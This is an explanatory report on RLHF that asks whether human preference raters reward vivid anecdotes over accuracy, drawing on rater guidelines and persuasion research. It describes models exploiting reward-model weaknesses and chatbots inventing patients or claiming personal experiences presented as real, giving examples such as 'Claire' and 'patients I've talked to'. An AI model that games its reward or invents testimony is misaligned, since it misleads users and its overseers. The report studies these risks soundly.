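# Do Human Preference Raters Reward Vivid Stories over Factual Accuracy?

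## How people's ratings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. The people who make these judgements are called raters. A language model is a program that continues text, and its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing. This produces a base model, which can write fluently about almost anything but doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further, on sample answers and on raters' judgements of which answers are better, until it follows instructions and suits its users. The result is an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in well-known chatbots.

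Researchers first developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train models to summarise text. Its appeal is that most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody can write a formula for a good one. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert treats this gap between judging and writing as a core reason the method works so well.

### From a rater's choice to a changed model

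In a hypothetical example, a user asks whether it is worth backing up a laptop. Answer A gives two reasons to do so (drives fail, and thieves target laptops) and recommends a weekly copy to an external disk. Answer B contains the same advice but opens with a story about Dennis, a doctoral student whose laptop died the night before his thesis was due. Dennis is invented, but the answer does not disclose this. A rater reads both answers and marks B as slightly better. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one preference pair.

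OpenAI gave an unusually open account of how it used such pairs in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked its outputs, four to nine of them for each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the team had far more comparisons than prompts. It used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model altered to take in a prompt and an answer and return a single number, the reward.

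The link between rewards and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a prompt *x* and two answers A and B with rewards *r*(*x*, A) and *r*(*x*, B), the probability that a rater chooses A is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

An answer's chance of being preferred depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance. An answer that is one point ahead is preferred about 73% of the time, two points ahead about 88%, and three points ahead about 95%.

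To fit the reward model to the raters' choices, the training program computes the probability that the formula gives to the chosen answer in each pair, then adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. The quantity it minimises is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the pairs. A single vote has almost no effect on the parameters, but a pattern shared by thousands of votes does. Suppose that answers with an anecdote beat otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The formula then fits best when the anecdote adds about 0.2 to an answer's score, since ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2, and a well-fitted reward model will add roughly that much to similar answers on prompts that no rater has seen.

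Much of what the rater thought never reaches the model. Developers often collect choices on a graded scale, but Lambert explains that they usually reduce the grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The chosen answer may be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one. The rater's reasons are also lost. In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert lists what the single number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's own psychology and the interface's influence. If Dennis raises an answer's score by 0.2 points and a factual error lowers it by 0.2, the two cancel out.

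Now the language model itself changes. It writes answers to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them at OpenAI, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read any of this output. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

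$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *y* is the answer, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training produces it, π<sub>start</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for the model before this stage, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model drifts further from its starting point. The team added it because a reward model only approximates its raters' judgements, and a language model that optimises too hard against the reward model ends up with answers that score well for the wrong reasons.

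The OpenAI reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by the raters they had learned from and about 70% of those made by other raters. This is close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other, about 73%. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), warned that the training rewards models for exploiting quirks of the labelling process, and that asking the same raters to grade the finished model shows only that it fits their ratings. If the raters overvalue vivid stories, their approval of the final model won't reveal the problem.

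### What raters are asked, and what they can check

Labs rarely publish their instructions to raters, and the public examples differ on how highly to rank truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues had OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data. For the final tests of the finished models, the team put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

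The AI company Anthropic gave its raters more discretion than OpenAI did. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two replies. The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and reported that the workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, though links are easy to check. The researchers dropped the votes that expressed the weakest preference and counted the rest equally. Their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI screened its raters partly for agreement with its researchers, whereas Anthropic picked people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations and let them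 decide what "helpful" meant.

A fuller and more recent guide comes from the chipmaker Nvidia. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected over 40,000 comparisons from more than 6,400 raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, with three to five raters on each pair. Raters first score each answer from 1 to 5 on five scales: correctness and completeness, coherence and clarity, complexity of language, length, and overall helpfulness. They then compare the two answers on a six-level scale, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", or mark neither as valid, and justify their choice in one or two sentences. Raters should base the choice mainly on overall helpfulness, then on correctness. Within correctness, following the instructions takes priority over factual accuracy.

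None of the five scales measures vividness, which is roughly how concrete, easy to picture and emotionally engaging a text is. But overall helpfulness covers any relevant quality that the other scales miss, so a rater who finds the opening about Dennis engaging can legitimately give credit for it there. A rater who suspects that Dennis is fictitious can tick a box for incorrect information, but Wang and colleagues asked raters to weigh the impact of errors rather than count them. In their example, an answer that gets only the date and city of a football tournament wrong is better than one that gets only the winner wrong. By that standard, which is sensible for most purposes, opening sound advice with an imaginary student is arguably a small fault.

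Limited time also restricts how much raters can check. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters took about seven minutes (419 seconds) on average just to choose between two long answers to a deliberately difficult query. The 29 professional raters behind *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, each completed about 40 three-way comparisons in an eight-hour day, or one every twelve minutes. In that time, a rater can read carefully and look up a claim or two, but can hardly check every claim in two or three long answers.

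Projects differ in whether they let raters look things up. The *Cheems* raters could use any tool they needed. Wang and colleagues encouraged web searches but banned AI tools, while *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) allowed both search engines and leading AI models under strict guidelines. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) showed raters retrieved reference notes next to the answers and had them score factual grounding before comparing the pair. Results from Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to how raters judge answers when they have a search engine or reference notes.

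Nvidia's raters skipped every prompt that asked for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so their choices don't directly show how raters judge answers on the subjects where an invented patient or client could do the most damage. Companies also collect choices from ordinary users, through thumbs-up buttons or by showing two answers side by side. These users have no rating guidelines to follow and, in the middle of a task, little reason to check the answers.

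### How human ratings combine with other rewards

In 2025 and 2026, human ratings are one of several sources of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often check the outcome automatically by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. For open-ended tasks, many now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that an AI rater (a language model in place of a person) applies one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how the verdicts add up to a single reward. Reinforcement learning on checkable or rubric-graded tasks is now a standard stage of training, according to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026). According to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), reward models built on preferences apply almost anywhere but can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but require an outcome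 that a program can verify.

Nvidia has documented one such mixture in detail. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained first in 21 environments at once, including mathematics, code, science, safety and chat, then on software engineering, and finally in a separate RLHF stage. An AI rater supplied the reward in that last stage and was also used throughout the first. The rater was trained on human preferences from the HelpSteer3 comparisons, votes on Arena (a public website where visitors compare chatbots) and newer data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a similar method, in which the AI rater compares every pair of answers to a prompt and the developers then adjust the rewards for length.

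An AI rater of this kind copies human taste and applies it millions of times. Rubrics can copy human taste too. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the model that writes the rubric and the model that applies it to reproduce raters' choices in preference pairs, so training favors criteria that help predict those choices.

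The evidence from Nvidia's larger model is more mixed. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that as models grow more capable, they increasingly exploit weaknesses in the reward model. Nvidia responded by building a bigger AI rater and running several rounds of RLHF. It also rewarded a specialist model for abstaining when unsure, then trained the main model to imitate this specialist and others for chat, coding and search. During the imitation stage, the main model's score on a benchmark that measures how well a model avoids made-up answers rose from 46.3 to 78.7. Training can therefore discourage fabrication regardless of what raters like. But abstention training works best where there is a right answer to compare with, and the Dennis example has none.

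It is hard to say how much any of this applies to the leading commercial models because, as Lambert notes, nobody outside the labs knows the balance of human and AI preference data used to train them.

### The argument under test

The worry about vivid stories can now be put as an argument with four premises:

1. Vivid text and stories move readers more than plain facts do.
2. Raters often miss factual errors.
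3. Their ratings reward vivid features.
4. Training passes this taste on to the model and enlarges it.

The conclusion is that trained models favour vivid framing and invented cases, that is, made-up people, events or testimony presented as real.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Psychologists test the first with experiments and often report the result as Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. If readers of a story rate a policy at 5.5 on a seven-point scale, readers of statistics rate it at 5.0 and the standard deviation is 1.25, then *d* is 0.4. Even a large *d* would not settle the third premise, because the readers are forming opinions about a policy, while raters are comparing two answers with a guide at hand. A rater may find Dennis touching and still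 choose answer A because it gets to the point.

The second premise depends on the raters' working conditions. Some raters are crowdworkers who weren't expected to check facts, while others are professionals with reference notes on the screen. The fourth premise depends on what else is in the training mixture. A gap of 0.2 points might grow under heavy optimisation, or a length adjustment and a reward for caution might outweigh it.

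The second premise, that raters miss errors, also supports less of the argument than the others. It is needed only to explain why models present invented cases as real. Without it, the argument still leads to models that favour vivid framing, because raters who caught every error could still reward true stories and examples openly labelled as made up.

Finding that a model invents many cases would not prove the argument right either. Base models learn from human writing, which contains many anecdotes, so a model might have learned to invent people like Dennis before any rater saw its answers. To show that the ratings are responsible, a study would have to find that the habit grew during the training that used them.

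## What counts as vivid, as invented and as accurate

Unlike the plain answer, the answer about Dennis tells a story, and its main character is invented. It is also longer and more detailed. A rater who prefers it may be rewarding any of these features, so a fair test of the argument has to separate them.

### The components of vividness

Most research on vividness starts from a definition by the psychologists Nisbett and Ross (1980), which Blondé and Girandola (2016) quote in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*. Nisbett and Ross wrote that vivid information tends to hold attention and stir the imagination because it is "emotionally interesting, concrete and imagery-provoking" and close to the reader in time, place or sensory experience. Dennis's story is emotionally interesting because the reader can feel for someone who loses a thesis the night before the deadline, and concrete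 because a dead laptop is easy to picture. A burglary on the reader's own street last week is more vivid than one in another country ten years ago because it is closer in time and place.

Psychologists usually measure concreteness by asking people to rate words on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. According to *Beyond concreteness* (2025), people agree that "table" and "banana" are concrete and that "freedom" and "justice" are abstract, but their ratings of words such as "game" and "side" vary widely. Concreteness and imagery are hard to tell apart in practice. When 21 students rated sentences on both for *The non-stop road from concrete to abstract*, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.94.

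Emotional interest is more independent. A speech about freedom can stir an audience without giving it anything to picture, and instructions for assembling a bookcase are concrete but dull. Some researchers have proposed that abstract ideas are grounded in emotion. Winter (2022) tested this with word ratings from ten languages and concluded that it is true of only a small subset of abstract concepts.

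Experimenters have made messages vivid in different ways. Blondé and Girandola list photographs, concrete words, and personal stories used instead of statistics, so an "effect of vividness" may be the effect of a picture in one experiment and of a testimonial in another. They also describe two experiments in which people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than plain ones, although the vivid messages didn't change their attitudes any more. Preference raters make this kind of judgment about a text, so they could favor vivid writing even when it doesn't affect what they believe.

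### What vividness is not

Vivid answers are often also long, warm or detailed, but an answer can have any of these qualities without being vivid. The examples below are all about computers and backups.

| Property | Meaning | Example with little vividness |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | An account of connected events that happen to particular characters | "A customer lost some files, contacted a recovery firm and got most of them back." |
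| Warmth | Friendliness and concern for the reader | "Good question! I hope this puts your mind at rest." |
| Assertiveness | How confidently a text states its claims, true or not | "Regular backups are unquestionably necessary." |
| Length | The number of words | A ten-page licence agreement |
| Detail | The number of specific particulars | "The drive holds 512 GB, weighs 45 g and has a five-year warranty." |

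Vividness can also occur almost alone. For example, "A failing hard drive may click like a fingernail on glass" is easy to picture, but it is short and cautious, and it has no characters, numbers or kind words for the reader.

Large studies of real text can measure some of these features separately. For *Effects of rhetorical devices on audience responses with online videos*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) had language students classify over 9,000 titles from two Chinese video sites. The students recorded whether each title used narrative or numerical evidence and, separately, whether it contained a figure of speech. About 71% of the titles were narrative and 19% had a metaphor, pun or similar device, so most of the narrative titles had none.

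Detail differs from vividness, but it is the easiest of these properties to confuse with it because adding particulars often makes a scene easier to picture. "Banana" is more specific than "fruit", although both words name things a person can hold, and a serial number is highly specific but evokes no picture.

### One question, five answers

A text's vividness does not indicate whether it is true. Freling et al. (2014) distinguish anecdotal information, which describes a specific instance, from statistical information, which summarises many instances in numbers. An anecdote can be true or invented, and a true one can be typical or very unusual.

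Suppose a user asks a chatbot what to expect from a new tablet for preventing migraines. The tablet and figures are hypothetical. Of every 100 people who take it, 60 have at least 50% fewer attacks, 35 notice little change and 5 stop because of dizziness. In this example, Amina and Robert are real patients, and Claire is invented.

| Kind of answer | Text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statistic | "Of every 100 people who take it, about 60 have at most half as many attacks, 35 notice little change and 5 stop because of dizziness." | True and harmless |
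| True, typical case | "Amina had eight attacks a month before she started the tablets and has three now." | True and mostly harmless |
| True, untypical case | "Robert stopped after nine days because he was so dizzy that he fell on the stairs." | True but misleading |
| Labelled hypothetical | "Imagine someone who has eight attacks a month. If the tablets help as much as they help most people, that might drop to three or four." | Harmless |
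| Invented case | "Claire, a 34-year-old teacher from Leeds, had eight attacks a month until she started the tablets last spring. She now has three." | False |

Only the answer about Claire is false, though it gives the user roughly the right idea of the tablet. Because its evidence is invented, the user wrongly believes that somebody observed Claire's recovery, and may trust both the tablet and the chatbot more. A model can just as easily invent a patient who contradicts the statistics as one who matches them.

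Every word of Robert's story is true, but a user who reads nothing else will expect dizziness, which makes only 5 people in 100 give up the tablet. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), a collection of news articles marked for passages that could bias a reader, has a sensible rule for such cases. Under this rule, one person's story is a problem only when the argument depends on it and the wider figures are missing or played down. If the chatbot adds that about 5 in 100 people stop for Robert's reason, the story becomes a useful warning. Even trained people find this difficult to judge. The two annotators agreed only moderately on which articles relied on a single victim in this way, scoring 0.62 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

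Amina's experience is common and Robert's is rare, but the user can't tell that from the two answers without the statistics. Amina's story also leaves out the 40 people in 100 who do less well.

A labelled hypothetical is an example that the writer says is made up. The one here is harmless because its label is clear and its outcome is likely. "Imagine someone who falls down the stairs" would be labelled too, but it would mislead as much as Robert's story does. The plain statistic can also be criticized, because it omits how many people would have improved on a placebo.

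In this report, factual accuracy means the share of an answer's checkable claims that are true. By that measure, Robert's answer scores 100%. Claire's should score zero, but a fact-checker who searches for a teacher in Leeds with fewer migraines will find no evidence for or against the claims, and may leave them out of the count. An answer can therefore score high on accuracy when its story is true but misleading, and possibly when its story is invented.

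### Composites, chatbots' experiences and fiction

Some cases are harder to classify. For example, a chatbot might combine Amina's improvement and Robert's dizziness in a single patient, Sofia. Each detail is true of a real patient, but no patient had both experiences. The user might conclude that people who get dizzy on the tablet can expect to benefit if they persist, which neither real case supports. If the chatbot presents Sofia as one real person, she is an invented case. If it explains that she is a composite of several patients, she is much like a labelled hypothetical.

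A chatbot might also claim personal experience, as in "When I get a migraine, lying in a dark room helps me." A chatbot can't get migraines, so this is invented testimony, even if most users see through it. "Many of the patients I've talked to swear by these tablets" is more deceptive because chatbots do talk to many people, and a user may not realise that the model ordinarily has no memory of those conversations. "Happy to help!" may be no more literally true, but it isn't invented testimony, because it is a courtesy and nobody treats it as evidence about migraines.

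If the user asks for a short story about a woman with migraines, Claire is acceptable because the user knows she is fictional. But the story could still teach the reader something false about the real world, for instance that the tablet cures everyone within an hour. The user may also intend the text for other people. Someone who orders a "patient story" for a clinic's website knows it is fiction, but the patients who read it may think the invented case is real.

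### Why detail convinces

Claire has an age, a job, a home town and a number of attacks. Such particulars can make an account more believable, although each one adds something that could be false. The conjunction rule, a basic law of probability, expresses this exactly:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \leq P(A)$$

Here *P*(*B* | *A*) is the probability of *B* if *A* is true. It can't exceed 1, so adding *B* to *A* never makes the whole more probable. Suppose an account contains five independent details, each 90% likely to be true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59%. With ten details it falls to about 35%. If the details are linked, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

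Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break this rule. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They then asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Almost everyone ranked the options correctly when told only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, which showed that the error came from how well feminism fitted the full description.

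Critics have objected that the students may have misread the wording, taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman tried several ways to avoid this problem. When they changed the plain option to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of people still rated the feminist version as likelier. When they avoided the word "probable" and asked people to choose a bet, 56% still bet on the feminist version. Misreading may explain some of the 85%, but it's unlikely to explain all of it.

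Expertise in the subject did little to prevent this error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 doctors to rank symptoms by how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung, or a similar condition, was to have them. On average, 91% of the doctors ranked an unusual symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the unusual symptom alone.

The pattern is especially relevant to stories when the added detail is a cause or a motive. Tversky and Kahneman told students about a Mr P., a businessman under police investigation. One group considered the possibility that he had killed an employee, and another that he had done so to stop the employee talking to the police. The version with the motive was ranked as more likely, although it excludes every other reason for the killing. Professional forecasters did much the same in 1982. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet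 Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47%, over three times as high.

Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability partly by how well an outcome fits a familiar pattern or follows from a cause, and a good story can make an outcome seem to do both. They point out that a lawyer who fills gaps in the evidence with guesses about motive can make a case more convincing, even though each guess makes it less likely to be true.

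They also designed their problems to bring out the error, so the percentages don't show how common it is in daily life. Changing the format of a question can reduce the error sharply. When they asked what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% of people gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked for numbers out of 100 men instead, only 25% did.

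Tversky and Kahneman point out that a useful statement balances the chance that it is true against how much information it gives. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" is a better forecast than "between 3% and 12%", though it is more likely to be wrong. They doubt that a preference for informative statements explains their results, because people made the same error with bets and numerical estimates. But raters judge helpfulness, not probability, so they may be right to prefer a more specific answer. This does not justify preferring the details about Claire, because her age and job give the user no information about the tablet.

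### When detail is a fair clue

The conjunction rule applies to two claims judged on the same evidence, whereas a witness's detailed account is itself evidence. Someone who remembers what a thief was carrying may have had a good view of the thief. If so, a listener has some reason to believe the more detailed witness.

Bell and Loftus (1988), in *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments*, gave mock jurors conflicting accounts of a collision between a car and a pedestrian, and found that the level of detail affected whom they believed and how they divided the blame. Bell, in *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, describes a 1989 follow-up in which a defence witness recalled that the culprit had dropped either "a few store items" or "a box of Milk Duds and a can of Diet Pepsi". When the prosecution witness admitted to not remembering the items, 47% of mock jurors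 convicted after the vague version and only 6% after the detailed one. When nobody asked the prosecution witness about the items, the detail made no significant difference. The jurors apparently treated recall of the items as a test of the witnesses' memory.

Detail may be a poor test of accuracy. Bell cites a 1981 study in which witnesses who identified the right culprit had worse memories for peripheral details. Minor details don't reliably persuade people either, as four later studies found that they had no significant effect on judgements of honesty. Research on lying is also mixed. In *Truth or lie* (2023), people's true statements were longer than their false ones, probably because they had more facts to offer, but an earlier study of written statements found the opposite.

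Detail is a weaker sign of honesty in a chatbot's answer than in a person's. A human liar has to think up particulars and keep them consistent, while a language model can produce an age, a job and a home town for an imaginary patient as fluently as for a real one.

A more concrete verb, without any added detail, probably does little to make a claim seem true. In 2010 the psychologists Hansen and Wänke asked 46 students to judge whether obscure trivia was true. The students gave more credence to statements with a concrete verb, such as "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", than to equivalents such as "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Lessing wrote it.) The effect was 0.48, on a version of Cohen's *d* for two ratings by the same person. *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements* (Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, 2019) repeated the experiment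 with 246 people on paper and 220 online, and found effects of only 0.08 and 0.11, neither statistically significant. On paper, the average ratings were 3.57 for concrete statements and 3.54 for abstract ones on a six-point scale. Claire is more likely to be believable because of the details about her and the impression that somebody must have met her.

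## Whether stories persuade more than statistics

A reader may believe every word about Claire and still not change their mind about the migraine tablets. Researchers have tested for more than forty years whether stories and vivid text persuade people more than plain facts, nearly always using messages written by people. Their results depend heavily on what they compared the stories with and what they asked readers afterwards.

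### Absorption in a story

The best-known explanation of why stories persuade is transportation, or absorption in a story. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, defined it as a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the story's events. People weighing an argument test it against their own knowledge and opinions. Green and Brock proposed that absorbed readers lose access to some of that knowledge and so argue back less. They also suggested that a story can feel like first-hand experience, and that readers who grow fond of a character may adopt the character's views.

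Green and Brock measured absorption with 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". In three of their four experiments, students read a nine-page story, adapted from a true account, in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. A reader could easily conclude that malls are dangerous or that psychiatric patients need supervision, though the story contains no explicit argument for either. Across the three experiments, more absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied. People who already feared such attacks might have found the story more gripping, so Green and Brock asked another 50 students about their beliefs weeks before they read it. Those earlier beliefs did not predict how absorbed the students became.

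To test whether absorbed readers argue back less, Green and Brock asked 69 students to reread the story and circle every "false note", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled about 4 passages on average, and the less absorbed half between 10 and 11. This is the closest the experiments come to a rater checking an answer, but Green and Brock didn't test whether the circled passages were wrong, so the result doesn't show that absorbed readers missed more errors. The causation could also run the other way, since a reader who finds a story implausible probably won't become absorbed in it.

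Green and Brock managed to change how absorbed readers were only in their fourth experiment. They had earlier told some students to look for words too hard for a fourth-grader, but several got caught up in the murder story and forgot the task. The fourth experiment used a milder three-page story, about a starving boy and his dog adrift on the ice, which gave the instruction a better chance of working. The word-hunters were less absorbed than ordinary readers and agreed less with the story's message about loyalty and friendship. Their agreement averaged 4.65 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.86 for ordinary readers (Cohen's *d* of about 0.34) and 4.50 for people who hadn't read the story. The word-hunters also remembered slightly less of the plot, and when Green and Brock adjusted for scores on a recall test, the difference in beliefs between the two groups of readers was no longer statistically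 significant. It remained significant in a second analysis, which adjusted for the thoughts that readers had listed.

Telling readers that a story was fiction made little difference. In the fourth experiment, they had to confirm before reading whether the story was fact or fiction, and the label affected neither their absorption in it nor their beliefs. In the earlier experiments, many students forgot the label, and the most common mistake was to remember fiction as fact. In the second experiment, though, the supposedly true version had more effect on two of the beliefs among students who remembered the label correctly. These results suggest that when a chatbot honestly presents an example as hypothetical, as in "imagine someone who has eight attacks a month", the example doesn't necessarily become less persuasive.

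Researchers have since qualified the idea that absorbed readers lose touch with the real world. *Narrative Transportation* (Green and Appel, 2024) describes absorption as a state that comes and goes, with attention peaking at moments of suspense. It cites work in which more absorbed people also thought more about themselves and the real world. A story that contradicts the reader's own experience can interrupt absorption and prompt criticism. Otherwise, more absorbed readers tend to find a story more credible. In Green's *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, 152 students read a story about a college reunion, and those who were more absorbed also judged it more realistic.

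An anecdote in a chatbot's answer is far shorter than any of the stories Green and Brock used. Health researchers often use brief testimonials, but it is an open question whether a two-sentence anecdote can absorb readers enough to stop them thinking about the topic itself.

### Why the meta-analyses disagree

A single experiment uses one or two stories, and another story might have worked better or worse. Researchers therefore pool experiments in meta-analyses. Many report the result as a correlation, *r*, between the type of message people received and how far they moved towards its position. For two groups of equal size, *r* converts to Cohen's *d* as follows:

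$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.1 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.2. The figures most favourable to stories come from *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016).

| Outcome | Studies | People | *r* | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
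| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

These are respectable effects of exposure to a narrative, but they don't show that narratives persuade more than statistics, as the premise requires. A page of good statistics might move readers just as far.

When researchers compare stories and statistics directly, stories have almost no advantage. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Effectiveness of Narrative vs. Statistical Evidence* (Xu, 2022) pooled 65 comparisons with 13,113 participants and found an average correlation of 0.016 in favour of narrative, or a *d* of about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.014 to 0.045, and its upper end corresponds to a *d* of only 0.09. An earlier meta-analysis by Allen and Preiss (1997) concluded that statistics were more persuasive.

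Averaging across all outcomes may hide opposite effects on different outcomes. Zebregs and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, analysed three outcomes of health messages separately. Statistics had the stronger influence on beliefs (what people think is true) and attitudes (what they think is good), while narratives had the stronger influence on intentions (what they plan to do). They suggest that beliefs and attitudes depend mainly on thinking, while intentions depend more on feeling. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found part of the same pattern in environmental messages. Narratives raised people's intentions and their perception of risk, whereas the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on circumstances such as whether the figures were local. By this account, Dennis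 could get a user to buy an external disk without changing the user's estimate of how often drives fail.

Freling and colleagues pooled 61 papers in 2020 and found that anecdotes persuaded more than statistics when readers were emotionally engaged, because the threat was severe, the issue concerned health or the reader was personally affected. Statistics were more persuasive for milder threats, other subjects and other people's problems. Xu found no significant difference either in health or outside it, except that narratives had an advantage in health messages promoting prevention. A person asking a chatbot about their own migraines is in the situation where Freling found anecdotes more persuasive, while a rater judging an answer to a stranger's question about laptops is closer to the one where statistics were.

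For text-based chatbots, the medium may be the most important qualification. *Vaccine communication* (Nan, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of health messages in which audio or video narratives changed attitudes and behaviour, while printed narratives had no significant effect. Printed stories can change beliefs, as Green and Brock's did, but text lacks much of what a speaker's face and voice convey.

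Most of these experiments also treat stories and statistics as alternatives, while real answers often contain both. Nan describes an experiment on the human papillomavirus in which a message combining narrative with statistics made people feel more at risk than either did alone. A story can also change how people act on a number they have just read. Freeman, Tanase and colleagues (2024), in *Can narrative help people engage with and understand information without being persuasive?*, describe an experiment by Ubel and colleagues in which everyone read that bypass surgery helps 75% of angina patients. Some then read one testimonial from a patient who had benefited and one from a patient who hadn't. Others read three from patients who had benefited and one from a patient who hadn't, which matched the statistic. More people in the second group chose surgery, even though both groups had the same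 figure. So if a chatbot tells Robert's story and then adds that only 5 people in 100 stop taking the tablets because of dizziness, the figure may not cancel the story's effect.

### Vividness without the story

Dennis's story is easier to picture than a failure rate, so an experiment that compares them tests vividness and narrative at the same time. Early reviewers often concluded from such experiments that anecdotes persuade more. Hoeken (2001), in *Anecdotal, Statistical, and Causal Evidence*, reports that Baesler and Burgoon counted the results of 19 experiments and found anecdotes more persuasive in 13, statistics in 2 and neither in 4. But this count leaves out the size of each effect, and Baesler and Burgoon suspected that the anecdotes persuaded more because they were more vivid. In 1994 they wrote vivid and plain versions of both an anecdote and a statistic, and found that the statistics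 were more persuasive when vividness was equal.

Hoeken tested the idea again in the Netherlands by having 324 people read an invented news report in which a mayor claims that a planned cultural centre will make a profit within four years. One version supported the claim with the example of a successful centre in another city, Groningen. Another cited a study of 27 centres, and a third gave reasons to expect visitors, such as a fire at a nearby cinema. Each argument was 75 words long, and readers rated all three as about equally vivid. On a seven-point scale, acceptance of the mayor's claim averaged 4.17 with the statistics, 3.67 with the anecdote and 3.62 with the reasons. The difference between statistics and anecdote is a *d* of roughly 0.36.

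Hoeken had deliberately weakened the anecdote by setting it in a much larger university city in a different part of the country. The anecdote also had no characters, only a building that made money. His result is therefore good evidence that readers can tell 27 cases from one, but much weaker evidence about stories. Outside the laboratory, nobody makes sure that a statistic is as vivid as the anecdote next to it, so readers normally meet the two advantages together.

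Taylor and Thompson's 1982 review, whose title calls the vividness effect "elusive", found little general support for the idea that vivid information is more persuasive, although individual cases did tend to persuade more than statistics. These findings can both be true if cases persuade partly for reasons other than being easy to picture, such as having a character to care about. Baesler and Burgoon's results suggest instead that vividness is what makes cases persuasive, and researchers haven't settled the question.

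Part of the trouble is that the standard definition calls information vivid if it is emotionally interesting and stirs the imagination. Braddock, Schumann and colleagues (2022), in *The Moderating Effects of "Dark" Personality Traits and Message Vividness*, repeat an objection that these are effects of a message, not features of it. If a text counts as vivid only when it moves people, then vivid texts move people by definition. The researchers instead define vividness by how specific a story is about people, actions, settings and outcomes. They illustrate the contrast with an older experiment that compared "an increase in the probability of an accident" with "a high risk of bloody, bone-crushing accidents". Their definition avoids the circularity, but it makes vividness hard to distinguish from detail.

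### What remains a day later

Most experiments question readers within minutes, which may favour statistics. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann gave people either one reviewer's experience of a hypothetical product or a count of its positive reviews. People estimated how likely another review was to be positive, once immediately and again a day later. Over that day, the average effect of statistics on their estimates shrank by 73%, while the effect of stories shrank by 32%.

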